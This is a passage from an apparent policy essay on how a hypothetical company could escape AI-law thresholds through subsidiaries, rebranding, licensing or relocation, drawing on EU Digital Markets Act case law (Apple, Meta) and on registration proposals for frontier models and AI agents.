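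Role and spending triggers fail in different situations. Suppose a payroll firm with 30 staff sells the agent under its own brand. The firm becomes the provider of the hiring system, and Fennick only has to help it comply. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 25, this help must respect trade secrets, so the two companies could easily disagree about how much Fennick has to reveal. A spending trigger avoids this problem because Fennick's budget is the same whichever company's brand is on the product. But the sample spending rule fails if Fennick splits its budget among subsidiaries. The EU's provider rule still works in that case, because one of the subsidiaries has to sell the agent.

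A disclaimer alone would not be enough to avoid the trigger under the EU Act, because sales material counts too. Fennick would have to stop advertising the product as a hiring agent and sell it as something else, perhaps an assistant for sorting documents.

The result for the contractor depends on what Fennick buys. If Fennick pays $900 million to have a model trained to its specification, it is spending that money on AI development. Suppose the contractor instead spends $850 million training its own model and licenses it to Fennick for $900 million. Fennick can argue that it bought a product and that its own research cost only $300 million. On that view, neither company has spent $1 billion on AI development, although the model is the same. Adding affiliates' spending together wouldn't change this, because neither company controls the other.

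Fennick gains little in the EU by moving abroad, since the AI Act covers any company that sells AI systems there, wherever its headquarters are. The sample spending rule doesn't mention location, so a court might limit it to domestic companies. Even if the court didn't, the regulator's inspectors would have no right to enter an office in another country.

Fennick can also combine moves by splitting its budget and selling only through the payroll firm. The payroll firm then has the provider's duties for the agent, and the spending rule covers nobody. The capability rule still covers the subsidiary that trained the model, but only if somebody discovers what the model can do.

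A legislature could respond with a trigger that a company can meet in more than one way, which Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for. For example, a law could cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year *or* trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company could not then escape the law by splitting its budget among subsidiaries, because the one that trained the model would still be covered. But each added alternative covers more companies, including some that are neither large nor dangerous.

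### How the Digital Markets Act combines triggers

The EU already has a law that combines several of these tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", large technology companies whose services many businesses depend on to reach customers. It is about fair competition, not AI safety, but it gives companies similar reasons to stay out of its reach. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three thresholds:

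- **Size:** The company had annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- **Reach:** The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Duration:** The service had that many users in each of the last three years.

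A company that meets the thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can try to show that, exceptionally, its service is not an important gateway. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds, but only after an investigation, which it should try to finish within 12 months.

The Act deals directly with two of Fennick's moves. It counts a whole corporate group as one undertaking, so creating subsidiaries doesn't help Fennick. It also applies wherever the company is based if the users are in the EU.

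Article 13 also bans splitting up a service to stay below the thresholds. If the Commission suspects this, it can demand any information it considers necessary. If a company fails to notify the Commission or persistently obstructs an investigation, the Commission can designate it using whatever facts are available. Similar powers would help an AI regulator deal with the in-house models that worried Kwon and Casper.

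At the end of 2025 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 regulated services, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Companies can rebut the presumption, as Apple did for its advertising and maps services. Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that both services met the thresholds but argued that neither was an important gateway, and the Commission agreed the following February. Although Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services do not meet the thresholds, the Commission began investigating them in November 2025, partly because cloud computing is crucial for developing AI.

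### Apple's five app stores and Meta's Marketplace

Apple has separate app stores for the iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch, Mac and Apple TV. It told the Commission that these were five services, in which case only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one service. The General Court of the European Union agreed with the Commission because people use all five stores for the same purpose, buying and selling apps, regardless of the device (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026).

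The court also mentioned Article 13. It held that the Commission may consider all the relevant facts when deciding whether several services are really one, partly to keep companies from circumventing the Act. It did not find that Apple had tried to do so.

However, the Commission had accepted that Apple's operating systems were separate services. The court saw no contradiction, because the Act defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls and an app store by what it does for users. An AI law could use either kind of definition. If it defined a hiring agent by its purpose, Fennick couldn't avoid a user threshold by selling one version for shops and another for offices. But every fine-tuned copy of a model might count as a new model with no users yet if the law defined models by their exact weights.

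Meta's case shows how hard it can be to rebut the presumption. Meta argued that Messenger was not an important gateway, partly because 73% of its users also had another messaging service. The General Court of the European Union (2026) found this too weak in its judgment of 3 June 2026, because the figure covered only Germany in a single year. A company must show with "a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong, and it can't rely in court on evidence it never gave the Commission. The court took the plausibility standard from its 2024 ruling against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and that ruling was still under appeal.

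Meta also objected that the Commission had counted people who used Messenger together with Facebook. Meta warned that this would discourage companies from developing separate features, because each feature might become a regulated service. The court replied that the Act's criteria for designation don't include innovation. This makes the law more predictable, but a company can't avoid designation by arguing that leaving it unregulated would have benefits.

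The Commission lost on Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods. On 31 July 2023, Meta limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. Five weeks later, the Commission designated Marketplace using data from the previous three years. The General Court of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that this was an error of law because the Commission had to consider the facts as they stood when it decided. The Commission also failed to explain how the change affected its conclusion.

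By then the ruling made little practical difference. Meta had taken measures to remove business users from Marketplace, and the Commission had dropped the service from its list in April 2025 after finding that it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described the effect as limited.

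Meta's change to Marketplace may not have been an evasion. If businesses no longer use a service to reach customers, there is less reason to regulate it as their gateway. But if Fennick divided its research among subsidiaries five weeks before a decision and the same engineers kept building the same model, the danger would be unchanged. The Marketplace ruling suggests that a regulator would have to examine such a late change and give reasons for disregarding it, so the regulator would need quick access to the company's records.

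The thresholds and the high standard for rebuttal have held up well in court, though the cases took almost three years. The ban on splitting services has been tested less, because neither judgment concerned a company that had deliberately split a service to stay below a threshold.

### Rules that would block Fennick's moves

An aggregation rule is the simplest way to deal with the three subsidiaries. The regulator needs to know who controls each company and how much each one spends, and most of this information should be in ownership and financial records. But the rule could also cover four unrelated start-ups, each spending $300 million, because one investment firm owns a majority stake in each. All four could then have the duties of a large developer even if they share no staff, data or models. The law could let such companies apply for separate treatment if they prove that they operate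 independently.

A rebuttable presumption works better against the disclaimer. Suppose the law presumed that an agent was meant for hiring if at least a tenth of its business customers used it to rank applicants, regardless of Fennick's terms. Fennick could rebut this by showing that it detects and blocks such use. The regulator would need to find out how customers use the agent, perhaps by surveying them or by requiring Fennick to report usage data from its logs.

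The presumption might apply to the vendor of an ordinary office assistant whose customers ignore its terms. The Digital Markets Act can require strong evidence from gatekeepers because they are very large companies with plenty of lawyers and data. A five-person vendor should be able to rebut a presumption with much less, perhaps by showing that it acted promptly when it learned that a customer was ignoring its terms.

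A legislature could deal with contractors and rebranding by making some duties impossible to delegate. Fennick could pay a contractor to test the model for dangerous capabilities, but it would still be liable if the contractor did the work badly. Likewise, if Fennick built the agent, Fennick would have to test it for bias even if the payroll firm sold it. The regulator would need the contracts and development records to establish who built what.

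A duty like this could be unfair to Fennick if the payroll firm retrained the agent and introduced a new fault. Fennick should therefore be responsible only for the version it supplied and for changes it could reasonably expect. It might still have to pay for a contractor's mistake that it could not have noticed. That seems acceptable for a company that chose the contractor and can demand compensation from it, but less acceptable for a small firm that relied on a well-known testing laboratory.

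A status-neutral minimum is a short list of duties that apply to everyone involved, much as some of the EU's rules on platform work protect couriers whether or not they are employees. Anyone who supplies or uses software to rank applicants might have to keep records and report serious faults. These duties would still apply after a rebrand, a disclaimer or a release of the weights, because the software would still be ranking applicants.

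The minimum would also cover a baker who asks a chatbot to compare three CVs, so complying has to be easy. Saving the conversation for a year might be enough. Enforcement is harder, because a regulator may never learn that the baker used a chatbot. The regulator would probably have to rely on complaints, which is a good reason to make employers tell applicants about the software.

None of these rules clearly covers the $900 million licence, because Fennick and the contractor are separate companies and nobody has mislabelled anything. A general anti-avoidance clause could cover it, because it would let the regulator disregard an arrangement that a company made to escape the law, and treat Fennick as if it had paid for the training itself.

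Proving why Fennick did it is difficult. Emails about staying below $1 billion would help, but a careful company wouldn't write them, and buying a licence can make commercial sense. A clause that depends on purpose might catch a firm that restructured for tax reasons just before a deadline and miss a better-advised firm that meant to avoid the threshold. The Digital Markets Act uses both purpose and effect. Its ban on splitting services covers companies that do so "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. A second ban, on gatekeepers, covers any behaviour that undermines compliance, whether through a contract, a technical change or the design of an interface.

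An AI law could also be based mainly on effects. The regulator might ask who decided how to train the model, who paid most of the cost and who received most of the benefit. If the answer each time was Fennick, the licence price would count towards Fennick's spending. This would be less predictable than a fixed threshold, so the law should let companies ask for a ruling before they sign. A company could still avoid the clause by really stopping its development of powerful models, just as Meta could remove business users from Marketplace.

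### Registering models and agents

Most of these rules assume the regulator knows who built the model and who sells the agent. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government of any country where they want to deploy them. A developer would disclose how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, which tests it ran and what it knows about the model's risks, and the government would keep this confidential. Registration wouldn't require the model to meet any safety standard.

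Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed this in 2023, with a threshold just above the largest model then available, OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose it because governments knew least about models beyond that point, not because they thought danger began there. A compute threshold is better suited to this than to deciding who has expensive safety duties, because including some harmless models matters much less if the developer only has to spend a few days filling in a form.

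Hadfield would also make commercial buyers check the register, much as employers check a recruit's right to work, and penalise those that didn't. This would help if Fennick moved abroad, because an employer in Ohio would risk a penalty for buying an agent that ran on an unregistered foreign model. The government could penalise the employer even if it had no power over Fennick. A small business could be penalised for trusting a vendor's false assurance, so the check would have to be quick and reliable.

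The government could also suspend a model's registration if it discovered a serious danger, and buyers would then have to stop using the model. Hadfield notes that buyers may need a technical system for checking a model's status continually, perhaps every time their software calls the model. A sudden suspension could disrupt thousands of businesses, including a hospital that uses the model to schedule operations. The government could reasonably reserve immediate suspension for urgent dangers and otherwise give users time to switch.

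Agents need a register for a different reason. A company has to give the authorities an address for serving legal papers, but someone who deals with an AI agent may not know who is behind it. Hadfield argues that if governments hold users or developers liable for what agents do, each agent must have a public link to a person or company accountable for it. An applicant who received a rejection from the payroll firm's agent could then look up whom to complain to. If the register also identified the underlying model, a regulator could trace the agent back to Fennick.

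The law still has to specify which of them must test the agent for bias. A register only makes it easier to find whoever has that duty.

Released weights leave the largest gap. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check the register, and believes open models are too small to meet the proposed definition of a frontier model. That is less reassuring now that the best open models outperform some closed models of the previous generation. If Fennick released its weights, an employer could build its own hiring agent without a vendor, and no sale would prompt anyone to check the register. The employer itself would have to register the agent, and a regulator might not learn that it had failed to do so until a rejected applicant complained.
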